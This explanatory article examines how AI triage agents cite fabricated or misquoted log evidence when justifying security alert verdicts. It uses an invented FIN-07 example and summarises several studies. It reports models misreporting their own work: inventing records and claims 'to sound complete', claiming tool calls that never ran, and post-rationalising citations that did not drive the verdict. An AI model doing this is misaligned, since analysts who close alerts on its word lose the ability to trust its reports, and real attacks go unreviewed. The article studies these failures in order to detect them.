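# Fabricated and Misquoted Log Evidence in AI-Written Security Alert Justifications

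## Security alerts and the evidence behind a verdict

Computers, network equipment and online services keep logs of events such as logins, program starts and connections to other machines. Organisations gather these logs in one place and run detection rules over them. When a rule matches, it produces an alert, a notice that some recorded activity looks suspicious. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so somebody has to decide whether to close each one or pass it on for investigation. Security staff call this first decision triage.

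Large language models now do part of this work. The model searches the logs, reaches a verdict (benign, malicious or uncertain) and writes a justification that cites evidence. Some of these justifications cite evidence that does not exist or describe real evidence inaccurately.

### The operations centre and its logs

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that handles alerts. The MITRE handbook *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) defines it as an organisation's focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. A SOC may also look for weaknesses in the organisation's software and hunt for intruders that no rule has caught. An organisation may run its own SOC or hire an outside one.

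The SOC's main tool is a security information and event management system (SIEM). According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a SIEM collects log data from firewalls, individual computers, applications and other sources, stores it centrally and analyses it. A record is one stored event with its fields, such as time, host (the machine concerned), process (the running program) and action. For example, a record might contain the time 08:31:10, host MAIL-02, account jlee, action "login" and source address 10.0.4.18.

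Analysts retrieve records with queries, and the query language differs from product to product. One log source may label an address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and timestamps from machines in different time zones differ unless someone reconciles them. A SIEM also holds only the logs the organisation sends to it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, which manage accounts on a Windows network, so no search can find events on the other two. Search results therefore depend on the field names, the time window and the coverage of the logs, as well as on what happened.

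Three other kinds of evidence are very common in triage. One is the process tree, which shows which program started which. If a user runs a downloaded installer from the browser and the installer opens a command window, the tree shows the browser, then the installer, then the command window. This matters to analysts because the same program can be routine or alarming depending on what started it.

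A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents. Renaming invoice.pdf to holiday.pdf doesn't change its hash, but changing one letter inside the file produces a completely different one. Analysts can therefore recognise a file whatever its name. A threat-intelligence hit is a match between something observed and an entry in a database of known malicious files, addresses or domains. For example, an analyst might look up the hash of an email attachment and find it listed as a password stealer.

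*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes how first-level analysts handle alerts in a university SOC. Students do the first-level work there, and the project placed researchers in the SOC as entry-level analysts. An analyst claims an alert from the queue and reads the addresses on both ends, the time and the type of event. The analyst then looks up the addresses and domains in internal databases and public services, a step called enrichment. After writing up the findings in the ticket, the analyst either closes the alert as a false positive or escalates it to a second-level analyst.

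Much of the time went to switching between unconnected tools. The researchers timed themselves working through eight real tickets by hand, and each took about 9 to 18 minutes. The final decision often depended on rules of thumb and experience.

### Why a wrong closure costs more

An analyst who escalates a harmless alert wastes the time of a colleague, usually one with wider access to the organisation's systems, who reviews the alert and closes it. Closing an alert about a real attack is worse, because a "closed alert may receive no further review" (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026). The same paper, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found that five common agent designs each dismissed at least 40.4% of attack alerts.

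People who triage alerts make this mistake too. *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* (Amir, 2026) reports one such case at the US Department of Homeland Security.

An attack on the outsourcing company Capita, in which nobody closed the alert, shows more clearly how fast the damage can grow. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reconstructs the attack. On 22 March 2023 an employee's machine downloaded a malicious script. Within ten minutes security software had detected it and raised an alert at the second-highest of Capita's four priority levels. Capita aimed to respond to 95% of such alerts within an hour, but its SOC isolated the machine only after 58 hours.

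The intruder took over an administrator account in just over four hours, long before staff got to the Capita alert. The attackers eventually took data on 6,656,037 people. Staff did still get to the alert because it was open. A wrongly closed alert leaves the queue, so no analyst is due to look at it again unless a later alert leads back to it.

A SOC cannot solve this by escalating everything. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of "alert fatigue", in which a team facing too many false positives misses real incidents or reacts to them slowly. The SOC therefore has to close most alerts quickly. Because closing an alert ends the inquiry, Tsegai and colleagues argue that the evidence for dismissing an alert should be at least as complete as the evidence for escalating it.

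### How a model does the same work

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it investigate, developers surround it with software that can run searches, and they give the model the alert along with a description of each search it may request. The work then goes round in a loop:

1. The model reads the alert and writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format such as "events for this host between these two times".
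2. The surrounding software carries out the request in the SIEM or another service.
3. The software adds the result, as text, to what the model has in front of it.
4. The model reads the result and either writes another tool call or stops and writes its verdict and justification.

Many systems follow a version of this loop called ReAct, for reasoning and acting. In the test environment that Tsegai and colleagues built, a model can request alerts by rule, host and time window, or search for every event that involves a given user or address. It can also request alert counts, search for unusual patterns, and look up the host that an identifier refers to. The model chooses what to search for and when to stop searching. The transcript keeps an error message if the SIEM rejects a query, and an empty result if the query runs but matches nothing.

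Banstola and colleagues print a full investigation of a real alert. A detection rule had matched traffic from a machine inside the university to an outside address, and linked it to a "command-and-control" server, the kind that attackers use to direct machines they have taken over. The agent, running on a model inside the SOC's own network, proceeded as follows:

1. It searched Splunk, a SIEM, for traffic between the two addresses.
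2. It looked up the outside domain and address on VirusTotal, a service that pools the judgements of many security products. Of 95 products, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the address.
3. It searched a second SIEM, Microsoft Sentinel, for the internal address behind the traffic.
4. It used that address to find the device's name and hardware identifier in the network's address-assignment logs.
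5. It looked up the device's owner in the university's account directory.
6. It wrote a report, which concluded that the machine was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain and address.

This is a good investigation, and close to what a student analyst would have done. But the model added the word "confirmed" when it described the domain as a command-and-control host. VirusTotal had returned only a count of products and a negative reputation score. Even when every search works, the model writes the justification in its own words, and these can differ from what the results show.

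In another ticket, the agent wrongly called harmless traffic malicious and advised isolating the host. The alert warned of a possible attack on a web server's database, and the agent treated the rule match and some VirusTotal detections as strong evidence. An analyst who read the report told it to check the traffic itself. The request was for an ordinary image whose file name contained "Reverse(1)", which was close enough to a database command to trigger the rule, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive. This error was less serious than missing a real attack, and it was caught because an analyst read the report.

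Such agents are attractive because they save time. Across the eight tickets, mean handling time fell from about 13 minutes by hand to about eight and a half with the agent, though the trial was small and the people who timed it had built the tool. Commercial systems run at a far larger scale. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, report that Google's triage agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts by June 2026, and they present automated alert closure as one of its uses.

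Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that waits five minutes by default, so that late events can arrive, and then investigates the alert in about a minute on average. It first assesses the alert's own details and stops if they point to low risk. Otherwise, it checks hashes, addresses and domains against threat intelligence, reconstructs the process tree, and runs further searches where it finds gaps. The analyst gets a true-positive or false-positive verdict with a confidence level and a written explanation, and can open a timeline of the steps.

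Microsoft documents a similar agent for its Defender security product that acts on its own verdicts. The agent resolves alerts it judges to be false alarms, marking them as false positives, and leaves incidents open for an analyst when it judges the threat to be real. It writes an explanation in both cases, and staff can filter the queue to find incidents it has handled. But staff will read the explanation for a closed incident only if they go looking for it, even though those explanations most need to be right.

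Systems differ in what they require a justification to contain. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), a triage system made of several cooperating agents, requires a report in a fixed format, with a verdict on whether the alert needs action, a brief rationale grounded in the evidence the agents fetched, and a list of the users, addresses, files and machines involved. If the alert needs no action, the report must also give the reason: the behaviour was suspicious but expected, the detection rule was faulty, the data contained errors, or there was too little evidence to tell. The last reason is an odd one to include, because it means unresolved alerts are filed with those that need no action.

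### An invented example: the alert on FIN-07

In this invented example, a detection rule raises an alert on FIN-07, a workstation in a company's finance department, because Microsoft Word has started PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands and scripts. The rule exists because a malicious document can use PowerShell to download and run more code.

A model investigates the alert by retrieving three records from the SIEM and requesting a threat-intelligence lookup and a search for new scheduled tasks. A scheduled task makes Windows run a program at a set time or at start-up, and attackers use them to keep their software running after a restart. The surrounding software labels the three records and the two results R1 to R5 so that the justification can cite them. The file in R3, update.dll, is a library, which is a file of code that other programs load.

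The model's verdict is benign, on five grounds. The table sets each one beside the item it cites.

| Label | What the investigation returned | What the justification states |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 09:14:02, FIN-07: Word starts PowerShell | Word starting PowerShell is normal for finance staff |
| R2 | 09:14:05, FIN-07: connection to 203.0.113.45, action "allowed" | R2 shows a blocked connection |
| R3 | 09:14:09, FIN-07: creation of update.dll, with the file's hash | (not cited) |
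| R4 | Threat-intelligence lookup of that hash: no record | The file is known to be clean |
| R5 | Search for new scheduled tasks, 09:00 to 09:10: zero rows | Nothing installed itself to survive a restart |
| R9 | (there is no R9) | update.dll carries a Microsoft signature |

In a SOC whose agent resolves false positives by itself, the alert on FIN-07 would now close, with the right-hand column as its explanation.

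## What makes a cited piece of evidence false

The FIN-07 justification contains several kinds of error. An analyst who checked only whether each cited record exists would notice that R9 does not, but would miss that the justification reports an allowed connection as blocked and makes a claim about finance staff that R1 cannot support.

Researchers often count all such errors as "hallucinations". *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, points out that a yes-or-no label does not distinguish between a contradiction, an unsupported addition, a swapped name and an invalid inference. An older scheme, which *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) traces to early surveys, separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add information that cannot be verified from the source. "Blocked" for "allowed" is intrinsic, and R9 is extrinsic.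 But the scheme does not cover a label that could mean two different records, or a record that the model retrieved and left out. Other schemes are more detailed (the Tool Receipts benchmark has six error types). Triage needs a scheme that follows the steps an analyst takes when checking a citation.

### Five conditions

A citation in a triage justification is sound if it meets these conditions:

1. Existence: the cited record, value or lookup result is in the stored logs or in the stored results of the investigation.
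2. Binding: the citation label leads to that record and no other.
3. Accuracy: the values in the justification match the values in the record.
4. Support: the record gives good reason to believe the claim.
5. Completeness: nothing that the model retrieved and left out would overturn the claim.

A checker has to identify the record a label names before comparing the reported value with it. Evidence is fabricated if the cited record or field doesn't exist, and misquoted if it exists but the justification reports its value incorrectly. Both errors can involve the same record. If R2 has an "action" field and the justification gives the wrong action, the evidence is misquoted. If the justification gives a user name and R2 has no user field, the user name is fabricated even though R2 is real.

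A label such as R2 identifies a record only while the software keeps the list that connects labels to records. This binding is easy to overlook because the label looks meaningful on its own. If labels restart at R1 for every alert and two justifications end up in the same ticket, "R2" refers to two records.

In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the list showing which record each label refers to is missing. They used saved runs of AI agents in a simulated bank. In one run, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and cited "in-3" as its source. The researchers asked other models which record the agent had cited. The bill was the likely answer because it contained the account number, but nothing showed that "in-3" meant the bill. The correct answer was therefore that the evidence did not settle the question.

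Without the list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named a record in 26 of the 28 cases that needed the list, and it named the right one in 22 of them. When the researchers supplied the list, Sonnet gave supported answers in 24 of the 28 cases. In the case of the bill, it gave the same answer with and without the list, but an investigator could check that answer only with the list.

Cited evidence can exist and still not support the claim it is cited for. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a system that extracts legal citations from court judgments and filters out any that do not appear in the text. Human annotators still marked some of the remaining citations as irrelevant to the legal issue, and most of those did appear in the judgment, so a filter that checks only for existence could not catch them.

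Completeness covers only what the model retrieved, so a model that ran one search and reported it fairly can meet the condition even if its investigation was poor. A justification that leaves out inconvenient findings does not meet it. Omission is a known weakness of automatic incident summaries. *DeepFaith* (2026) cites work by Kramer and colleagues in which summaries that models wrote without human help often left out key details and also introduced factual errors.

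### The FIN-07 grounds, one by one

The claim that update.dll carries a Microsoft signature fails on existence because the investigation produced no R9 to compare it with. The file might be signed, but the model did not check its signature.

The claim that the connection was blocked is inaccurate. The label leads to a real record, but the record's action field is "allowed". This matters because FIN-07 may have downloaded something from the outside address, which it would never have reached if the connection had been blocked.

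The claim "The file is known to be clean" is also inaccurate. The threat-intelligence service had no record of the file, but the justification reports that the service had rated it harmless, which is a different result.

R5 does not support the claim "Nothing installed itself to survive a restart." The search behind it covered 09:00 to 09:10, but the suspicious activity began at 09:14, when Word started PowerShell. The search also covered only scheduled tasks, and malware can survive a restart in other ways.

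The claim "Word starting PowerShell is normal for finance staff" is also unsupported. R1 shows that it happened once, on one machine. To show that it was normal, the model would have had to compare other finance workstations over a longer period, and it didn't search for that data.

Omitting R3 is a failure of completeness. In time order, Word starts PowerShell, FIN-07 connects to an outside address three seconds later, and a new library appears four seconds after that. An analyst would expect this sequence if a malicious document were downloading more code. The justification mentions update.dll but leaves out when it appeared. Few analysts who saw R3 would accept that this was routine finance work, even if the model had quoted everything else correctly.

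None of the grounds fails on binding, because the surrounding software attached the labels and kept the list.

### The co1bld hostname

The *DFIR+AI Primer* from Cyber Triage, a tool for investigating compromised computers, describes a real error much like the claim about finance staff. The primer's writer was using Anthropic's model Claude to examine LNK files, which are Windows shortcut files. The files carried the hostname "co1bld", which meant they came from a different machine. Claude explained that co1bld was a standard hostname on the computers Microsoft uses to build Windows, and that the files were therefore not suspicious.

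When the writer asked for a reference, Claude replied that it had none and that the explanation had seemed plausible given the naming convention and context. The staff found no mention of the hostname online, so Cyber Triage still flags LNK files that contain it.

The files in this case existed and contained the hostname that Claude reported, so the citation would pass any check of existence and accuracy. But the case for ignoring the files rested entirely on a claim about what Microsoft calls its build machines, which nothing in the files could support. The claim may be true, but the writer learned that it had no source only by asking.

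Cyber Triage therefore recommends different checks for items cited from the data and facts the model has added. A simple query by path or time can confirm that an item is in the original data. For an added fact, somebody has to consult another source, such as a threat-intelligence feed, and judge whether the fact matches it.

### How each kind of evidence goes wrong

The same conditions apply to every kind of evidence, but the typical mistakes differ.

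| Evidence | Fabricated | Misquoted | Genuine, but does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log record | A login that no search returned | "Blocked" for "allowed" | One login, cited as proof of a habit |
| Process tree | A parent process that appears in no record | The tree has Word above PowerShell, and the justification names the browser | Two real records, joined through a reused process number |
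| Hash | A string that came from no file | The stored hash with two characters changed | The correct hash of a different file |
| Threat-intelligence hit | A lookup that never ran | "No record" reported as "clean" | An old result, cited for the file's status today |

With log records, the model can invent the event, alter one of its fields, or invent the field itself. *Sola-Visibility-ISPM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer questions about an organisation's accounts and permissions, gives the lowest score to an answer that invents a table, column or field. General remarks, such as that privileged accounts are risky, lose fewer points because they are not claims about the particular organisation. The same distinction is useful in triage, where a model can say from general knowledge that attackers often use PowerShell but needs records to say that the organisation's finance staff often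 use it.

A model can also copy a field correctly but misread whom it refers to. In cloud systems, people and programs often work through temporary credentials, and the log records the credential used for each request. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore sets a design goal of tying activity to the lasting identity behind the credential, because staff use that identity to decide which account to disable.

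A process tree is false when a model links a process to the wrong parent. Windows gives each running process a number, and it can reuse the number after the process ends. Suppose Word runs on FIN-07 as process 4120 until 09:20, and a backup program gets the same number at 11:00. The log shows that process 4120 started PowerShell at 09:14. A model that looks up 4120 and finds the backup program will copy every number correctly but still write that backup software started PowerShell, which sounds harmless.

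Hosts can reuse process IDs, so Microsoft's logging tool Sysmon gives each process a second identifier, the ProcessGUID, which is unique across a network of centrally managed computers. The guide *process events* explains that the host will not reuse this identifier. When a justification wrongly joins two process records, the claim is inaccurate if a tool returned a correct process tree and the model misdescribed it. If the model joined the records itself, each record is accurate but the join is unsupported.

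A hash must be copied exactly, and an analyst can't judge whether two files are similar from hashes that differ by one character. A copying mistake can also clear a file that nobody checked. If the model looks up a hash with one wrong character, the service will almost certainly find no record, and the model may then report "no record" as "clean" in its justification.

A correct hash can belong to the wrong file. Sysmon's record of a process starting includes a hash of the program file. On FIN-07 that program is PowerShell, a genuine part of Windows. If the model looked up the hash from that record instead of the one from R3, the service would correctly identify a Microsoft program, and the justification could then describe update.dll as a known Microsoft file.

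In threat intelligence, "no record" means only that the database has no entry. A service could return it for a harmless spreadsheet that one company uses internally, or for a malicious file that an attacker made this morning. Similarly, Tsegai and colleagues saw that agents searching a SIEM often treated an empty result as a reason to close the alert without establishing that they had looked at enough data. A lookup result also needs a date, because an address that belonged to an ordinary web shop in January may be under an attacker's control in June.

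### Paraphrases, counts and inferences

Justifications rarely copy a record word for word, so the conditions also have to work for paraphrases. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources, which provides a good test for them. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

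Their example is a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. "Harrison was 25 when the album came out" passes the test, although the passage never gives his age. Similarly, R2 shows only that FIN-07 connected to 203.0.113.45, so "FIN-07 was able to connect to 203.0.113.45" is a sound paraphrase, but "FIN-07 downloaded malware from 203.0.113.45" is not.

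The test only works on a complete statement. Nobody can check "he was 25 years old" without knowing who he was and when, so Rashkin and colleagues first write out the sentence's full meaning in context. A checker would have to do the same with "it connected out shortly afterwards". Rashkin and colleagues also deliberately don't assess whether the source is true. If the clock on FIN-07 is an hour slow, a justification that repeats its timestamps still reports the log accurately, even though the log is wrong.

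Counts are harder, because the number may not appear in any single record. Rashkin and colleagues discuss the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* films last 558 minutes in total. The source lists the three films at 178, 179 and 201 minutes, so the arithmetic is right, but the reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the figures are all for the cinema versions. "Account jlee failed to log in 14 times between 08:00 and 08:30" is a similar claim. It is sound if its label leads to all 14 records, or to the stored result of a counting query with the right account and time window, but not if the label leads to only one failed login.

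A benchmark called ALCE, which Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, has a formal way to treat several sources together. It scores citation quality apart from the correctness of the answer. Let s be a statement and C the set of passages it cites. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the text P supports s and 0 if it doesn't, as judged by a model trained for that purpose. The statement's citation recall is 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ(C, s) = 1, with all the passages in C joined together. A single citation c is irrelevant if both of these hold:

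- φ(c, s) = 0, so c does not support the statement by itself.
- φ(C without c, s) = 1, so the other passages support it without c.

A citation gets a precision of 1 if the claim it supports has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. For example, the claim "FIN-07 connected to 203.0.113.45 three seconds after Word started PowerShell" might cite R1, R2 and R5. Together they support the claim, so recall is 1. R1 does not support the claim by itself, but R2 and R5 cannot support it without R1, so R1 is relevant. R2 is relevant for the same reason. R5, the search for scheduled tasks, adds no support, so it scores 0 and average precision is two thirds.

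These scores depend only on the passages the answer cites. Leaving R3 out of the FIN-07 justification would not lower its ALCE scores, so completeness has to be a separate condition.

A true statement can also carry the wrong citation. If the justification had cited R1 for the outside connection, the statement would still be true, but an analyst who opened R1 would find a process starting and no connection. The citation would be inaccurate, and changing the label would fix it. Until someone corrects the label, the analyst cannot tell this mistake from an invention.

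A report can include the right facts and still cite them invalidly. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same evidence from an Android phone and asked for a forensic report with references. Every report included all 27 facts that the researchers had approved as reportable findings. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave valid citations in 168 of the 189 places that needed one, Qwen3 235B in 145 of 189, and the small Llama 3.1 8B in none of 135. The researchers note that an invalid citation may point to real evidence under the wrong identifier or to evidence that doesn't exist, and that investigators should check for these separately.

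When a model words an inference as an observation, the simplest rule is to judge the sentence as written. If a lookup service has no record of a file, "The file is known to be clean" is inaccurate because it reads as the result of the lookup. "The service has no record of the file, so it is probably clean" reports the lookup accurately, but the result doesn't support the conclusion. Both are bad reasons to close an alert, but the second lets the analyst see the weak inference. The word "confirmed" in the university SOC's report was a milder case of an inference worded as an observation.

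Das and colleagues also tested a phone for which their rules allowed no reportable findings. The models still produced 65 claims, of which the researchers labelled 38 unsupported and only one contradicted. The models often turned technical records into claims that went beyond them. Das and colleagues warn that files, timestamps and identifiers do not by themselves establish who used a device or what that person intended. In a SOC, a login record for jlee shows that somebody used the account, but that person may have stolen the password.

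People also find this line hard to draw. Across both phones, the first two rounds of labelling agreed on 494 of 612 claims, and the researchers, who did all the labelling themselves, had to settle the other 118. Any count of "unsupported" claims therefore depends partly on who is judging, although whether R9 exists does not.

### False evidence and wrong verdicts

A verdict can be wrong even when all the evidence it cites is genuine. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested five models on logs of attacks and of ordinary activity. The researchers checked the models' reasoning against the logs for 19 false alarms, each raised by at least four of the models. In 18 of the 19, the models relied heavily on the names of files, processes or tasks. In one case, they flagged a scheduled task called "clear_logs", which ran a file called "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat".

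The task and the file were real, and the models had quoted their names correctly. A citation for the claim "a task named clear_logs ran this file" would be sound. The models wrongly concluded from the names that an attack was under way. The researchers add that four of the 19 cases would be hard for anyone to label without knowing more about the organisation, so even careful reasoning from genuine records can lead to the wrong verdict.

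A verdict can also be right when the evidence cited for it is false. Suppose the company had approved a Word document that uses PowerShell to fetch update.dll from a supplier. The benign verdict on FIN-07 would then be right, but R9 would still not exist and R2 would still read "allowed". A test that scored only verdicts would count this as a success, yet the AI could cite the same invented signature to close the next alert, where the file is malicious.

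### Correct citations that did not drive the decision

A justification can also cite correct evidence that played no part in the model's decision. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in systems that retrieve documents and then answer from them. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model also retrieved that document and it causally affected what the model wrote.

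They give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. If the model took the answer from the document, the citation is faithful. If it already knew the answer and then looked for a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call the second case post-rationalisation, and the reader sees the same text in both cases.

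Wallat and colleagues had a model called Command R+ answer questions with citations. They then copied a few words from each answer into another document, where the words had no relevant context, and asked again. When the altered document was one the model had retrieved but not cited, and the new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited that document 57% of the time. When the document was chosen at random, the model cited it 12% of the time.

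Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model and counted every case, whether or not the copied words reappeared. The citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

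The models and methods differ too much to compare the rates directly. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered document does contain the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the documents. The test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a document, but it is weaker evidence about where the answer came from.

A model's citations may not show what its decision was based on. As *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) explains for legal reasoning, a model can invent a citation while its verdict follows the real law, or cite a real authority on which its verdict does not depend. In triage, a model might call an alert benign because most alerts from that rule are benign, and then find a record that fits. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that establishing faithfulness requires examining the model's internal workings, not just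 its inputs and outputs. A partial test is still possible by changing the relevant information in the cited document, as Wallat and colleagues suggest. If the model neither changes its statement nor turns to other evidence, the citation was not faithful.

The five conditions do not require faithfulness. An analyst deciding whether to accept a closure needs to know whether the records justify it, and the records can justify it even if the model reached its verdict in some other way. Faithfulness matters more to a SOC manager who reads a month of justifications to decide which alerts the agent may close unsupervised. If the agent has actually based its verdicts on the name of the detection rule, its written reasons are a poor way to predict how it will treat the next attack.

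## Why language models invent or misreport evidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. At each step, it calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given the preceding text, and the software picks one. The model does not go back to the SIEM as it writes. In the FIN-07 justification, it produced the word "blocked" and the label R9 in the same way as the correct parts, so the wording doesn't show which parts are wrong.

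*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave accurate tables from a research project's result files alongside three unsupported claims about the project's design, such as what one of its scripts did. It presented both in the same tone. When the researcher challenged it, the model replied that it had invented the claims "to sound complete".

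A model's explanation of why it misreported evidence is also generated text, so it is weak evidence about the cause. Changing one thing about the task and counting the errors is a better test. Researchers have tested some causes of false evidence this way, but others are still inferred from the mistakes engineers see.

### Copying an identifier and recalling a fact

A SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long and has no pattern that would help a model predict the next character, so the model has to find the hash in its input and copy it token by token. Suppose, for illustration, that a hash takes 40 tokens and the model copies each one correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that the whole hash is right is 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96%, so roughly one hash in 25 would contain an error. A model that copies individual tokens reliably can therefore still get long identifiers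 wrong.

If the hash is not in the input, the model still has to write something after "SHA-256:", and a made-up string that looks like a hash may be a more likely continuation than a statement that no hash was provided. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) reports that in two of five trials, a Mistral model claimed to have resubmitted a computing job although it had called no tool. In one of those two trials, it also gave a job ID that appeared in no tool output. Token-by-token prediction could explain this error, but the trials did not test that explanation against others.

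Models also guess when they try to recall facts. One measure of this is how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly. If a hypothetical model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly and had a guess rate of 60%, it would guess on 12 of the other 20, so it would answer 12% of all questions falsely, not 60%.

Such a rate doesn't predict how often a model will misquote a log. A model recalls facts from its training, but it has to read this morning's records from FIN-07 in its input, because no training data could contain them. A model that guesses freely about history may still copy an "action" field correctly. Guessing matters more when the log lacks the information and the model fills the gap from general knowledge, as Claude did when it explained the hostname co1bld.

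### Longer prompts and similar records

The more text a model reads, the more details it can mix up. Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Syntax*, measured one form of this confusion in rules for Snort, a program that watches network traffic for known attacks. They asked 27 models to write detection rules from a description of a network and the known vulnerabilities of its devices. In some scenarios, the prompt also included proof-of-concept exploits, which are published examples of code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

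The researchers counted a rule as hallucinated if it met either of these conditions:

- It contained an IP address that matched none of the addresses in the context, leaving aside placeholders such as HOME_NET.
- Its description named a vulnerability or exploit that was neither in the context nor logically linked to a vulnerability that was.

Exploit examples raised the share of hallucinated rules from 2.81% to 12.91%, and wrong addresses were then the more common fault. They also raised the share of rules with valid syntax from 67.23% to 74.83%, so anyone who checked only the syntax would have seen an improvement.

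Di Filippo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The exploits lengthened the input from about 7,500 tokens per rule to more than 58,000. They also contained their own addresses, which a model might copy into a rule, and led the model to attempt more detail than it could manage. Models may also have memorised addresses from rules in their training data. The comparison can't separate these reasons, because each exploit added length, addresses and detail together. Equally long text without addresses would be a useful control.

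In triage, a model can take the right field from the wrong record. FIN-07 and FIN-08 may run the same programs within the same minute, and their records may differ by only a few digits. Gurram (2026) tested the effect of such a mix-up in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, using simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The software changed one value in an agent's first tool call, so that a request for one patient's record might return another patient's. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 286 pairs the answer changed from right to wrong, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. The agents often failed to notice that a genuine record was about the wrong subject.

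In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw related errors when agents looked for the causes of faults in cloud systems. Some agents blamed the services that logged a database error, when the fault was in the database those services shared. Others tested a connection on the wrong port, got a genuine failure, and could then mistake it for a symptom of the fault. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate kinds of failure, so the cases don't show how common each kind is.

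Giving a model less data can help. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), Riddell, Riddell and colleagues tested six open models on a similar task and withheld one type of data at a time. Withholding alerts about calls between services often improved the diagnoses, by up to about 7 percentage points. The researchers noticed that these alerts were numerous and noisy, and obscured rarer but more important signals. This supports the general worry about long inputs, but it is still an inference that long inputs cause models to swap similar hosts or times.

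### Verdicts without the records

Sometimes the model doesn't have the records, because the organisation never collected them or nobody searched for them. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) tested what happens when nobody searches. They took two half-hour sets of logs from one web server in a public dataset. One set covered an attack that included scanning, password guessing and an attempted break-in, and the other covered a quiet period. They then made up an alert with only the text "Suspicious behaviour".

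In the baseline test, a model received the alert and a summary of the logs from Suricata, a network monitoring program. The summary listed the number of events and alerts, the most frequent alert types and the most active addresses. The model then had to give a verdict. In the full workflow, the same model worked through separate steps:

1. It chose up to four predefined queries, could write one query of its own, and picked keywords to search for in the plain-text logs.
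2. The software ran the searches.
3. In a second prompt, the model summarised the results.
4. In a third prompt, it read the summary and either gave a verdict or asked for one more round of searching.

Each model went through each test 100 times on each set of logs.

| Model | Attack, baseline | Attack, workflow | Quiet period, baseline | Quiet period, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 benign, 99 uncertain | 94 malicious, 6 uncertain | 14 benign, 86 uncertain | 1 malicious, 89 benign, 10 uncertain |
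| Gemma 3 27B | 100 benign | 81 malicious, 4 benign, 15 uncertain | 100 benign | 52 benign, 48 uncertain |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 uncertain | 100 malicious | 100 uncertain | 100 uncertain |
| Qwen3 30B | 35 benign, 65 uncertain | 95 malicious, 3 benign, 2 uncertain | 63 benign, 37 uncertain | 1 malicious, 85 benign, 14 uncertain |

None of the 400 baseline runs flagged the attack. The paper's text describes all the models as calling it benign, but its results table shows 264 of the runs ended in "uncertain". Only Gemma always answered "benign", whichever logs it had, and it often left its justification empty. A SOC that closed every alert with a benign verdict would have dismissed the attack in 136 of the 400 baseline runs and in 7 of the workflow runs.

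The workflow showed the models records that the baseline left out, although Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes both versions as having the same data and attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model. The baseline summary covered only Suricata's logs. In the paper's worked example, the main evidence of an attack was 286 failed logins for a user called daryl, and the login logs were among the plain-text files that only the workflow could search. The workflow added the queries, the separate steps and the extra records all at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one helped.

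The test was also very small, with one attack and one made-up alert. A hundred runs on the same logs show how consistent a model is, but not how it would handle a different attack. The models were cheap and well behind today's best.

Still, the result shows fairly clearly that these models could not recognise an attack from a summary that left out the key records. It doesn't show that missing records make models invent evidence, because Eilertsen and colleagues did not count false citations, and "uncertain" was a reasonable answer to the baseline question.

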